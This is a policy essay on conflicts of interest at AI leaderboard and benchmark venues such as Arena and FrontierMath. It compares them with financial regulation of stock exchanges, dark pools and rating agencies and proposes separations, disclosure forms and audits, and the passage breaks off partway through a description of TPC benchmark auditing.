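Courts disagree about which contracts count as swaps. By November 2026, federal appeals courts had split two to one over Kalshi's sports contracts, and the losing sides had filed three petitions with the Supreme Court (Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). That month, a federal judge in Manhattan decided that sports contracts from another company, Novig, were not swaps (Tupikova (2026), in *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). In a separate case over bets on the capture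 of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, prosecutors argue that the contracts are swaps because they "are inherently economic" (Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

The case for treating a contract on an AI leaderboard as a swap is stronger than the case for a bet on a football match, because a developer's rank can affect its sales and its ability to raise money. No court appears to have ruled on a leaderboard contract. If courts decided these contracts were not swaps, prosecutors could still use the wire fraud law, as they have against Spagnuolo, but the CFTC would probably lose its authority over the contracts.

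Even if the contracts are swaps, Arena would not become a regulated benchmark administrator. An employee who altered a score to move a contract's price might violate the ban on manipulation, which the CFTC used against the Libor banks. US commodities law does not clearly require Arena to protect traders from an honest mistake in its ranking.

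## Which roles should be kept apart?

Financial law places almost no duties on AI rankings, so a venue that wants to keep conflicting roles apart has to write its own rules. Finance has six kinds of rule it could adapt, ranging from the weakest, which limits when a person who holds two roles may act in one of them, to the strongest, which bans holding both.

### A duty to stand aside

Congress wrote the specialist's negative obligation into section 11(b) of the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, after hearings on the manipulation of share prices in the 1920s. Some specialists had taken part in that manipulation. The section still forbids specialists and exchange officials to pass on information about customers' orders that other members cannot see.

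Congress also considered full separation, and told the SEC to study by January 1936 whether the same firm should be able to act as both broker and dealer. The roles stayed together, and in 1975 Congress removed the Act's limit on specialists to "reasonably necessary" trades and gave the SEC more freedom to set rules, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The limit remains in the SEC's Rule 11b-1, which FindLaw reproduces. An exchange must limit specialists to necessary trades "so far as practicable" and monitor them systematically, and the SEC can order it to suspend or cancel a specialist's registration.

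This kind of rule depends on close supervision, which the exchange did not provide between 1999 and 2003. In 2008 the exchange narrowed the role by replacing specialists with designated market makers, who do not handle customers' orders as agents or see them before other traders do. Electronic rivals had also made the role less important. The exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from about 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009.

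The nearest equivalent for AI rankings is a limit on automated judges. A ranked developer's model would grade answers only when an answer key, a program or a person could not, and it would never be the only judge of that developer's models. Venues can fairly object that the best automated judges come from the companies they rank.

A venue can do this with less grading by keeping one main judge and adding a second, from another developer, only where the first has a conflict. Comparing each of 30 models with every other produces 435 pairs. If three of the models come from the main judge's developer, the second judge has to grade only the 84 pairs (19%) that include at least one of them. People can settle the pairs on which the two judges disagree.

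### Walls inside a firm

A company with an information barrier can run two businesses while preventing some employees from seeing what others know. Investment banks adopted stricter barriers after their analysts had recommended shares of companies that the banks wanted as clients. In 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle cases over this practice.

According to WilmerHale (2015), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), now requires firms to prohibit investment bankers from reviewing drafts of research on shares. An earlier rule only restricted such reviews. For research on debt, the ban also covers traders and sales staff, unless the research is for institutional investors.

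Credit rating agencies have a similar duty under Rule 17g-4, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). They must have procedures to stop employees from leaking clients' confidential information, trading on it, or revealing a rating before it is published.

ITG's information barrier failed because one executive ran businesses on both sides of it. An AI developer that builds or funds a benchmark should therefore keep the questions away from its model teams and from any manager who supervises both model and benchmark work. OpenAI verbally promised not to train on FrontierMath, but the promise did not limit who inside the company could open the files.

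Developers would lose a useful way to study their models' mistakes, but rivals without access never had it. A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether a barrier works.

A developer that holds a benchmark's private questions could, with little effort, make it easier to check that its model teams haven't seen them by storing the questions on a single server that records every visit. A few named employees outside the model teams would run the test and report only the total score. The number of runs would also need a limit, so that the developer couldn't test many checkpoints and pick the one that scored best.

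### Splitting the regulator from the market

The Nasdaq stock market had several dealers in each stock. Congress and the SEC saw less need for a duty to stand aside there because they expected competition among them to protect customers. In 1996 an SEC investigation found that the dealers had widely avoided competing on price.

Prices on Nasdaq could move in eighths of a dollar, but dealers quoted many stocks only in even eighths, such as $20.00 and $20.25. This kept the gap between bid and offer at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if dealers had narrowed the gap to an eighth. Dealers sometimes harassed others who broke the convention.

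The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) owned Nasdaq and also policed its dealers. It knew of evidence for the pricing convention by 1990 but did not investigate properly. Its managers asked member firms to evaluate the examiners who inspected them, and a senior executive described punishing one firm as a service to "our market maker customers". In New York, committees drawn largely from dealer firms helped decide who could join. They delayed some applicants likely to make heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, and placed restrictions on others.

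A committee led by former senator Warren Rudman recommended completely separating the market from its regulator, according to the SEC Historical Society. In January 1996 the NASD put them into two subsidiaries under the same parent, each with a board split equally between directors from inside and outside the industry. The NASD also promised to protect its regulatory staff from commercial pressure and to spend an extra $100 million over five years, mainly on surveillance and enforcement.

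Separate subsidiaries still had to share information. Nasdaq paid the regulatory subsidiary more than $138 million for 2002 and 2003, but the SEC found in 2005 that Nasdaq had failed to pass on some of what its staff had noticed.

After the specialist scandal, the New York Stock Exchange created the post of chief regulatory officer, who reported to the board instead of to senior managers, as the SEC noted in its 2005 order. A board committee took over decisions on the regulatory staff's budget, pay and size.

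In 2006 the exchange merged with an electronic rival, Archipelago, and became a for-profit company. It moved regulation into a nonprofit subsidiary, NYSE Regulation. The exchange originally planned to give the parent company's directors most of the seats on the subsidiary's board, but it reduced them to a minority before it won approval, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2006). It also agreed to guarantee the subsidiary's funding and to require the trading business to refer possible violations to the subsidiary, a requirement that addresses the weakness Nasdaq had shown.

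The NASD wanted to go further, arguing that an organisation running an exchange for profit would still have a conflict when it regulated the firms trading there. In 2007 the NASD and the New York exchange combined their regulation of brokerage firms to create FINRA. The exchange hired FINRA in 2010 to watch trading on its market too, but took much of that work back in 2016. Regulation and business are therefore less separate in American stock markets today than they were ten years ago, although FINRA still does much of the work.

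At an AI ranking venue, the comparable staff are those who decide which models to list, how often to show them and which votes to discard. They would answer to outside directors rather than the head of the business. Founders can object that a company with a few dozen employees cannot run a second organisation, and that the people who best understand the scores also have to explain them to customers.

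One independent ranking officer would be enough to start with. Only outside directors could dismiss the officer, whose pay would not depend on sales. Colleagues would have to report any customer's request for special treatment. At $500,000 a year, the officer would cost Arena half a percent of its annualised revenue.

### Who may own the venue

Stock exchange members had traditionally owned their exchanges together. Once exchanges became ordinary companies, a single trading firm could try to buy a large block of shares. The SEC feared that a firm that controlled an exchange would order it to overlook the firm's violations, or that the exchange would hesitate to pursue them even without an order.

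In 2006 the New York exchange's parent company therefore barred any shareholder from casting more than 10% of the votes or owning shares that carried more than 20% of them. Anyone above 20% had to sell the excess back to the company. The board could waive these limits with the SEC's approval, but it could not let a firm that traded on the exchange go above 20%. The SEC (2004) had proposed a 20% cap on brokers' stakes in all self-regulatory organisations, but it approved limits exchange by exchange instead of adopting that general rule.

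If Scale AI had copied these limits word for word, Meta could still have bought 49% of the company, because the shares it bought carry no votes. An AI version would have to limit a developer's financial stake as well as its voting power. The New York exchange's rule that directors be independent of every firm trading there would have been more effective, because it would have barred Alexandr Wang from keeping his seat on Scale's board after he joined Meta.

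Limits on developers' stakes can be very expensive. A 20% cap would have cost Scale more than half of the $15 billion Meta invested, to protect leaderboards that are a sideline to its data business. Scale could instead put the leaderboards under a separate board with no members from Meta and guarantee their budget for several years. A venue without an owner like Scale can keep ranked developers' employees off its board at almost no cost.

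Rule 17g-5 also bars a rating agency, and the analysts who produce a rating, from directly owning shares in the company they rate. If Epoch AI followed the same rule, it would have to sell any shares it holds in developers that it ranks.

The second limit bars an agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. At Arena's annualised revenue of $100 million, the threshold would be $10 million, and Arena would need at least eleven customers to keep them all below it. But if a venue had to leave out its largest customer's models, its ranking could lack OpenAI or Google and would then be of little use to readers. It would be better to limit how much the venue sells to each developer.

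### Affiliates under outside supervision

Regulators sometimes let a venue keep an affiliate and have another organization oversee it. In 2005 Archipelago was buying the parent company of the Pacific Exchange. According to the SEC, Archipelago had ties to several brokerage firms and asked for exceptions from the exchange's ownership limits. The Pacific Exchange also had an agreement with the NASD under Rule 17d-2, which lets one self-regulator take over another's responsibility for a firm that is a member of both. These conditions arose from a merger rather than a scandal, but the worry was still that an exchange might be lenient with a firm whose profits it shared.

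US stock exchanges can still own brokerage firms that send orders on to other markets, usually on the conditions that FINRA examines the firm, other exchange members do not have to use it, and the exchange does not give it confidential information or early notice of changes to the trading system. A dark pool's operator may still trade in its own pool if it discloses this.

Prediction markets may also have affiliates that trade on them. Kalshi, for example, has used its affiliate Kalshi Trading as one of its market makers. US futures law requires an exchange to minimise conflicts of interest but does not flatly prohibit affiliates from trading on it. Regulators are now scrutinising such affiliates, which may lead to stricter conditions.

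Google could adopt this arrangement for Game Arena without selling Kaggle or withdrawing its own models. An organisation with no stake in Google would rerun some of the Google models' games, and Kaggle would announce each new game to all developers on the same day. Google has already open-sourced the software that connects models to the games. This helps outsiders check how a match works, but not whether Google's model team knew about the next game early.

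The announcement rule would cost nothing and a modest rerun would cost little, but the rerun would catch only a large distortion. If an outside organisation replayed 100 games and counted each as a win or a loss, it could typically estimate the model's true win rate only to within about ten percentage points.

### Keeping sales staff away from ratings

The strictest of the six rules applies to credit rating agencies. Under SEC Rule 17g-5, as amended in 2014, an agency may not issue or maintain a rating if anyone who helps to determine it, or to develop the methods behind it, also takes part in sales or "is influenced by sales or marketing considerations". The SEC made the amendment in response to a law that Congress passed after the mortgage crisis. SEC staff had examined the three largest agencies and found that employees who brought in business appeared to have raised commercial concerns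 with the people who wrote the rating criteria.

The ban took effect in June 2015, and the SEC can exempt a small agency if separating the roles would be inappropriate, according to the SEC's *August 2014 Amendments to Existing Rules and New Rules*.

The SEC said a rating agency could still hold a single meeting with a client by bringing two teams. The sales team would leave while the analysts discussed credit, and the analysts would then leave before anyone discussed fees. Telling a client the price of a rating counts as sales, but a conference talk on credit analysis generally does not. A sales manager who presses an analyst can put the agency in breach even if the rating doesn't change.

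Rating agencies and consumer groups wanted opposing things from the SEC. Some agencies wanted a duty to manage the conflict instead of a ban. Critics of the agencies wanted the SEC to stop managers from punishing analysts after a client complained. SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar objected that the wording "sets an impossible standard for compliance" and had no limiting principle, according to Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014). He had a point, since every analyst knows that the agency needs customers.

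The SEC has nevertheless enforced the rule. Morningstar's rating agency paid $3.5 million in 2020 over analysts who had helped win clients, and S&P paid $20 million in 2022 over sales staff who had pressed analysts about a mortgage security. These cases show that the ban is workable but did not end the pressure.

Separating roles at a ranking venue would mean keeping sales staff out of decisions about which models to list and how often to sample them. Arena's policy leaves these decisions partly to the company's judgement. A salesperson with an impatient customer has a reason to ask for an early score or extra battles. The best objection comes from small companies, where the main salesperson may be a founder who also wrote the ranking code.

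To avoid Piwowar's problem, a venue could write its rule to restrict actions rather than influence. Only named employees without sales targets could change the listing and sampling settings, and the venue would record any request from the sales team. A founder who has to do both jobs could have a colleague approve each change that affects a paying customer.

### The case for letting insiders in

Strict separation can stop a useful venue from getting started. When the SEC (1963) studied exchange members who traded on the floor for their own accounts, it considered the defence that they made trading easier for others and kept prices steadier. Pipeline needed its affiliate for a similar reason, and a new benchmark may need a developer's money.

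Temporary help can become permanent. Pipeline's affiliate was still trading in the pool more than five years after the launch. A benchmark's contract could prevent this by setting an end date. For example, the funder might have sole access to the questions for 12 months, after which the venue would either show them to every developer or replace them.

Separating roles without losing expertise is harder. In 2006 two trade associations complained that the New York exchange's independence rules would exclude nearly everyone with significant recent experience and make regulation worse. Ten years earlier, the SEC had accepted that insiders understood complicated markets and could respond quickly to problems. AI venues also depend on insiders. OpenAI's staff found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and a rule keeping them away from the benchmark would have left more of those faults in place.

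Exchanges used this knowledge without handing over control. The New York exchange put member firms on committees that could advise on its trading rules. At the NASD, people from the industry made up the majority of each disciplinary panel, but a professional hearing officer presided. An AI venue could likewise invite every developer to report faulty questions and comment on new rules, while people with no tie to a developer made the decisions. The venue would have to give all developers the same chance to advise, or advising would become another form of private access.

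### What the venues have published

The table compares these separations with the venues' published rules and known arrangements. A venue may also have unpublished internal rules.

| Separation | In place, at least partly | Promised | Missing or not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranked developer's model is not the only judge | FrontierMath checks answers by program; people vote in Arena's main ranking | None known | Artificial Analysis used one Google judge for GDPval-AA in January 2026 |
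| Model teams cannot read the questions | Epoch AI withholds 20 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems from OpenAI | Developers promise ARC Prize not to keep its test data | OpenAI can read the other FrontierMath questions |
| Ranking staff are independent of the business | None known | Arena promises the same method regardless of commercial interest | Arena's policy does not cover who oversees these staff |
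| No ranked developer has a board seat or a large stake | METR is a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies | ARC Prize keeps people with an interest in a lab out of decisions about testing it | Meta owns 49% of Scale AI; Arena's policy does not cover investors or directors |
| An outsider checks an affiliate's results | Game Arena's software is open for inspection | None known | Scale AI's account of its research arm does not mention Meta's stake |
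| Sales staff have no say over the ranking | METR sells nothing to AI companies | Arena and Artificial Analysis say that developers cannot buy a place | Arena's policy does not mention sales staff |

Most of the promises are about payment or method rather than people. Arena's policy has precise rules for models and votes, but it does not specify who may make exceptions. It also does not bar someone who sells to a developer from deciding how to treat that developer's models. Arena could add both rules without changing how it calculates scores.

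## What should be disclosed, and does disclosure work?

Since 2019, American dark pools have had to publicly disclose, on the SEC's Form ATS-N, whether their owners trade in them and who can see customers' orders. AI ranking venues have no such duty, but most of the form would suit them with little change.

### Why the old form was not enough

Dark pools had filed an earlier form since the late 1990s, but the SEC kept it confidential. A few operators published theirs anyway. The SEC wrote in *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) that operators had often provided only "minimal, rudimentary, and summary disclosures". The Consumer Federation of America found that the published forms rarely covered fees or conflicts of interest. Pipeline's warning that unnamed affiliates might trade in its pool was equally general.

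Several brokers wanted the SEC simply to publish the old form. The SEC refused because that form did not cover what the operator's affiliates did in the pool. The SEC also considered banning operators and their affiliates from trading in their own pools, but chose disclosure.

Some evidence suggested that these ties affected customers. *Institutional Order Handling and Broker-Affiliated Trading Venues*, by Anand, Samadi and colleagues, examined 330 million institutional orders. Brokers that sent a large share of orders to pools they owned filled less of their customers' orders, and at higher cost. The data came from 43 brokers in October 2016, according to FINRA's *High Broker-Affiliated ATS Order Routing Associated with Lower Fill Rates, Higher Costs*. The researchers allowed for differences between stocks and orders, but brokers that favour their own pools may also differ in other ways.

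### Who trades in the pool and who sees the orders

Part II of the SEC's *Form ATS-N* covers conflicts of interest in seven items, mostly yes-or-no questions that require an explanation after certain answers.

Items 1 and 2 cover trading by the operator's own desks and by its affiliates. If these desks or affiliates can send orders to the pool, the operator must describe each type and state whether it trades for itself or for clients. The operator must also disclose whether they get the same services as other customers, whether any has agreed to supply orders, and whether the pool can pass customers' orders to another market that the operator or an affiliate runs. These items would have required Pipeline to disclose its affiliate's agreement to fill early customers' orders.

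Under Item 3, the operator discloses whether customers can opt out of trading with it or its affiliates, but it doesn't have to offer an opt-out. UBS suggested requiring operators to honor opt-out requests, but the SEC replied that its new rules were about disclosure.

Item 4 covers arrangements with other trading venues. Some firms wanted to limit it to preferential deals, but the SEC kept it broad because a customer might care where an order could be sent even if nobody received special treatment. Item 5 covers other products that the operator or its affiliates sell to the pool's users, such as trading programs and data feeds, and whether all users get them on the same terms.

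Items 6 and 7 are about confidential data. If employees who can see customers' trading information also serve another business, the operator has to identify that business and summarise what those employees do. It also has to describe its written safeguards, who can see which data, and why. These items would have covered the executive who ran ITG's secret desk while keeping his access to POSIT.

Craig Viani of Liquidnet, which runs dark pools itself, counted these ties in the first answers from 31 pools (*The “Company” You Keep*, 2019). The operator's own desks could trade in 23 pools, and its affiliates could trade in 25. Of the 23 operators whose desks could trade, 11 disclosed that those desks received different services than some other customers did. Customers could opt out of trading with the operator in 18 pools. All but three pools shared employees with another part of the business.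 POSIT, by then owned by the trading firm Virtu, let customers avoid its operator's affiliates but not the operator's own desks.

### What public filing adds

Anyone can read the completed forms on the SEC's website, and computers can compare them because every operator files in the same format. Previously, an operator only had to notify the SEC. Now the SEC reviews each form before it takes effect, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Significant Changes to Regulation ATS* (2018) explains, and can declare it ineffective after a hearing.

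When an operator changes an answer, it must attach a copy that marks what it has added or deleted, so customers don't have to compare two long documents to find the change. If a pool that excluded affiliates decides to admit them, the operator normally has to file a material amendment. Themis Trading's *SEC Adopts Disclosure Rules for ATSs* (2018) puts the notice period for material changes at 30 days, which gives customers time to leave.

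The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) estimates that a first form takes about 128 hours to complete, including 29 for Part II. Operators file about five amendments a year, each of which takes a little over nine hours.

### What changed after 2018

Nobody appears to have measured whether Form ATS-N reduced conflicts or gave customers better prices. Outsiders do use the forms; for example, TabbFORUM's *Measuring What Matters* (2025) compares all 33 pools that had them on file. But the forms are difficult, and even Brett Redfearn, the SEC official in charge of trading rules, said in 2019 that they were not "the easiest to read" (Markets Media's *Form ATS-Ns Shed Growing Light on Dark Pools*).

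An earlier disclosure rule in stock trading had mixed results. In 2014 FINRA began publishing each dark pool's weekly trading in each stock, and in 2016 it did the same for dealers that trade directly with customers away from exchanges. *When A Market Is Not Legally Defined As A Market*, a working paper by Topbas and Ye (2023), estimates that trading costs rose by 12.8% in the dark pools and fell by 11.7% at the dealers. Topbas and Ye argue that well-informed traders used the figures to find the busiest venues. Dealers could turn these traders away, but dark pools had to accept them under their fixed rules, and other dark pool customers lost money as a result. Developers might likewise make better use of new data about a leaderboard than its ordinary readers would.

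Viani's own employer, Liquidnet, shows another limit of disclosure. Its public forms described two safeguards. Before an employee got access to confidential data, a manager had to explain that the access would not harm customers and that Liquidnet had disclosed it to them. Supervisors also had to certify every month that their staff's use of the data followed company policy. Managers and supervisors did neither, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025). A group that advised on protecting customers' data disbanded in 2021, but Liquidnet kept describing it to customers until its new owner's internal auditors noticed in 2023. Liquidnet paid $5 million to settle these and other charges without admitting or denying the findings, according to Reuters' *Liquidnet pays $5 million fine to settle US SEC charges* (2025). The SEC found no sign that data had improperly left the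 firm. The SEC could compare the specific statements in the forms with what Liquidnet did, but customers reading the forms could not have known that the safeguards were missing.

### Eight questions for a ranking venue

The table adapts Part II to AI rankings and answers the questions for Arena and FrontierMath from public information. The numbers in brackets show which items each question comes from.

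| Question | Arena | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the venue, its owner or an affiliate have a model in the ranking? (1, 2) | None known; some of its investors have also funded ranked developers | No; unknown whether Epoch AI owns shares in ranked developers |
| 2. Which ranked developers pay the venue, and for what? (5) | OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft buy evaluations; unknown how much each pays | OpenAI commissioned the core problems and Tier 4 and paid for a data audit; Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation |
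| 3. Which developers get questions or data that others do not? (4, 5) | Customers get samples of votes and conversations; unknown which customers get what | OpenAI could read every question in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of 48 in the original Tier 4 |
| 4. How many private tests has each developer run? (1, 2) | Unknown | Unknown for OpenAI, which has its own copy of most problems |
| 5. Who decides whether a score is published? (none) | Arena, for public models; it sends private scores only to the developer | Epoch AI, for its own tests; OpenAI, for tests it runs itself |
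| 6. Do all developers get the same terms? (1–6) | Arena promises one ranking method for all released models; terms of individual contracts unknown | No, OpenAI has exclusive access |
| 7. Who can see private scores or questions, and what are they forbidden to do with them? (6, 7) | Unknown | OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems; unknown which employees can open them |
| 8. Can readers set aside the scores that a tie may have affected? (3) | Partly, since Arena labels some scores as preliminary | Partly, since Epoch AI has reported some scores separately for problems OpenAI could not read |

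Question 8 replaces the dark pool's opt-out, which lets a fund refuse to trade with an affiliate. Leaderboard readers can only ignore certain scores, so they need to know which ones to ignore.

The public record covers money and access better than it covers private tests and who sees confidential material. Arena must already know how many variants each developer has tested and which employees can see the scores, so it could answer questions 4 and 7 with little research. If the form took 29 hours, like Part II, and staff time cost $150 an hour, the first version would cost about $4,350.

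Epoch AI would have had trouble filling in the form in November 2024, because its contract stopped it from naming OpenAI. A venue that had promised to publish the form would have to refuse such a clause or break its promise.

### A register of private tests

Arena could answer question 4 with a public register of every variant. It would open an entry before the variant's first battle, with a start date and an anonymous code for the developer. When the test ended, Arena would add the number of votes and the score. A variant that the developer withdrew early would stay on the register. Arena would name the developer when the developer released a model from that group of variants, or after six months if it released none.

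Suppose the register shows that a developer tested ten variants in 3,000 battles each and released the winner, which had scored 1300. A reader who knows only the number of variants and battles can work out that luck probably added no more than about 10 points on average, which is what it would add if the variants were identical. She can estimate this more closely if the register lists all ten scores. Say they average 1282 and have a standard deviation of 12 points. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 6.3 points over 3,000 battles, so it accounts for 6.3²/12², or 28%, of the variance. About 28% of the winner's 18-point lead over the average, or 5 points, is therefore probably luck, and a better estimate of its score is 1295.

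Developers have good reasons to object to publishing private models' scores. Competitors would learn from a high score that a strong model was coming, and journalists might treat a failed experiment as a failed product. Publishing the names later than the scores would address much of this, though rivals could still guess a model's developer from its style. Arena already shows visitors a private model's code name after they vote, and Singh and colleagues linked 27 such models to Meta, so the score is the main thing that Arena keeps secret.

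The SEC heard similar objections to Form ATS-N. It dropped a plan to make dark pools attach their manuals and marketing materials, and accepted summaries for some other answers. It decided that the public benefit justified publishing answers even where they might still reveal something commercially sensitive.

Developers could also avoid the register by testing variants with their own paid reviewers. This would remove much of the problem, because a variant that scored well with those reviewers by luck would be no more likely to get lucky with Arena's voters. Arena would sell fewer evaluations, however, and visitors who enjoy trying unreleased models would have fewer to try.

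Medicine already has registers of this kind. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide a failed trial or change its goal afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main goal in advance. Other changes in research may explain part of the drop, but one would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing their best results.

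### Rankings and consumer law

A venue that does not disclose its ties can still break the law if it makes false claims. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU called its information objective and unbiased, but the FTC alleged that it gave higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid for them. The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees and their friends and relatives wrote most of the customer reviews praising the site. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle.

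To win a similar case against an AI ranking, the FTC would have to show that the venue made a claim or left out a fact in a way likely to mislead reasonable readers, and that the claim or omission was important to their decisions. It would not have to prove intent to deceive. Arena's promise of one ranking method for all released models is specific enough to test. Evidence that a customer had bought extra points would be enough to show that the promise was false, but evidence that developers buy evaluations would not, because Arena says openly that they do.

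A more specific FTC rule, added in 2024, prohibits a business from misrepresenting a review site it controls as independent if the site covers its own products. Knowing violations can bring penalties of more than $50,000 each. Among AI rankings, Google's Game Arena fits the rule most closely, since Google owns Kaggle and one of its managers called the platform independent. But Google openly announced that it had launched the platform with Kaggle, and a ranking based on chess results may not count as a review. Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI probably does not give it the control that the rule requires.

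The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an AI ranking, and its power over nonprofits such as Epoch AI is limited, but competitors can sue for false advertising. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a maker of food supplements alleged that a buyers' guide claimed to be independent while a rival secretly paid the guide's author. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, treating the guide's star ratings as opinions but holding that false claims of independence could break the law. A developer that suspected a leaderboard of favouring a rival would therefore do better to challenge what the leaderboard said about itself than to dispute the ranking.

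### When disclosure makes advice worse

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which students guessed the value of coins in a jar. Each student saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from another student who had examined it closely. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers with advisers in the second group about that incentive.

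| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice $4.00 higher. The students trusted it less, guessing $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35. But that $2.67 difference was smaller than the increase in the advice, so their guesses were still $1.33 higher than without disclosure. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected.

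The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and their advice was about coins. The same researchers found similar problems in 2011, when students estimated house prices. In experiments by Sunita Sah and others (2013), disclosure made people trust an adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. That pressure is probably weak for someone reading a leaderboard alone.

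Other experiments have been more encouraging. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced biased advice when its recipients could also punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they knew they would have to disclose it. This finding is the best argument for requiring disclosure from ranking venues, because they can often turn down a sponsor or limit its access. But disclosure can also have almost no effect. In 2021 Susannah Rose and colleagues reported a trial at the Cleveland Clinic in which patients received letters about their doctors' payments from industry. Some patients learned about the payments from the letters, but the letters did not noticeably change patients' trust in their doctors or whether they kept their appointments.

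A warning that a developer funded a benchmark leaves readers to guess how far to discount the score, which the students with the coins did badly. Numbers help readers judge this better. For example, Epoch AI published GPT-5.4 Pro's scores separately for the FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI held and for the rest, so a reader can calculate that the gap in Tiers 1–3 could easily be due to chance. Few people will do this, but a researcher or rival developer can do it once and publish the answer. The calculation still depends on the numbers being accurate and complete, and a reader of the register would have to trust Arena to list every test.

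## Who should audit a ranking, and who should pay the auditor?

An auditor with access to a venue's records could check that its register of private tests is complete. In April 2005 the New York Stock Exchange had to accept an auditor of this kind when it settled with the SEC over its failure to police specialists.

### The audit the SEC imposed in 2005

The exchange agreed to put $20 million into a reserve fund and to hire an outside "regulatory auditor" every two years from 2005 to 2011. Under the SEC's order, the auditor had to judge whether the exchange's systems for watching, investigating and disciplining floor traders were well designed, and whether the staff followed them. The main problem was bad procedures, which an audit would have missed if it checked only whether staff followed them. Analysts were following those procedures when they looked at one random day a month.

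The auditor could read files, interview staff and traders, watch trading and run its own tests. It had to send its findings to the exchange's board and the SEC within 45 days of finishing the audit. The exchange's internal auditors had found many of the same weaknesses in the 1990s, but managers could ignore their reports because they weren't shared outside the exchange.

The exchange chose and paid the auditor, although the SEC's staff could reject its choice. The exchange had to add money if the $20 million fund ran out. Anything left over went towards a fifth audit or wherever the SEC directed, so the exchange saved nothing by hiring a cheap or quick auditor. Over eight years, the fund came to $2.5 million a year, or about 0.2% of the exchange's 2003 revenue.

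The order also made the exchange's chief regulatory officer accountable. Every year for five years, he had to swear that, to the best of his knowledge after reasonable inquiry, the exchange had kept its promises to the SEC, including those remaining from its 1999 settlement.

Finally, the exchange had to test cameras and microphones on the trading floor for 18 months, covering at least 20 stocks. Staff had to review at least three hours of trading in each stock every month. The recordings were synchronized with the electronic order records, so an investigator could match what people said and did at a specialist's post with the orders on the specialist's screen.

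Little is known about how well this worked. The exchange had to print the auditor's overall conclusions in its annual report, but the full report on weaknesses went only to the board and, in confidence, to the SEC. No published study appears to have measured whether the audits reduced violations, and their effect would be hard to isolate because the exchange made other changes during the same period. It installed software that by default blocked a specialist's own trade when a customer's order could take its place, and it replaced specialists before the last two audits.

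The audits also covered only the policing of floor traders. In 2012 the exchange paid $5 million, the SEC's first financial penalty against any exchange, for sending market data to paying subscribers before it reached the public feed. That practice had begun in 2008, in the middle of the audit period.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

Much better evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants but not others.

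The experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and 233 of them, chosen at random, entered the new system. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, lists four changes:

- The plant no longer picked its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies went back to randomly chosen plants and repeated the measurements.
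- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with plants under the old one, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

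Some audit firms worked in both groups at once. They reported more honestly when the pool paid them but kept distorting their figures when the plant did, so lack of skill was not the problem.

The experiment cannot show which of the first three changes mattered most, because they began together at the same plants. The fixed fee was also higher than plants had typically been paying, so some auditors may have done the work properly because they could now afford to. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so comparing the two years gives some idea of its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that someone might repeat their measurements. The fall in pollution can only be credited to all the changes together, so a venue that copied one of them, such as the central pool, could not count on the same result.

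In January 2015 the regulator changed its rules for the whole state. According to 3ie, the new rules required auditors to be assigned at random and their work to be double-checked.

### How computer makers check each other

The computer industry has audited its own benchmarks for decades, and it does so without taking payment out of the companies' hands. In the 1980s, database companies ran their own speed tests and advertised the results, which buyers could not compare. Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to write common tests. One of them, TPC-C, measures how many orders a minute a system can process for an imaginary wholesaler. A result goes through five steps:

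1. A company builds a system and runs the test according to the council's written specification.
2. It hires an auditor whom the council has certified. The auditor may earn nothing from the outcome except the fee, and must not have advised the company on how to score well.
3. The auditor checks the size of the database, the timing, and whether the data survive failures such as a power cut, and then signs a letter.
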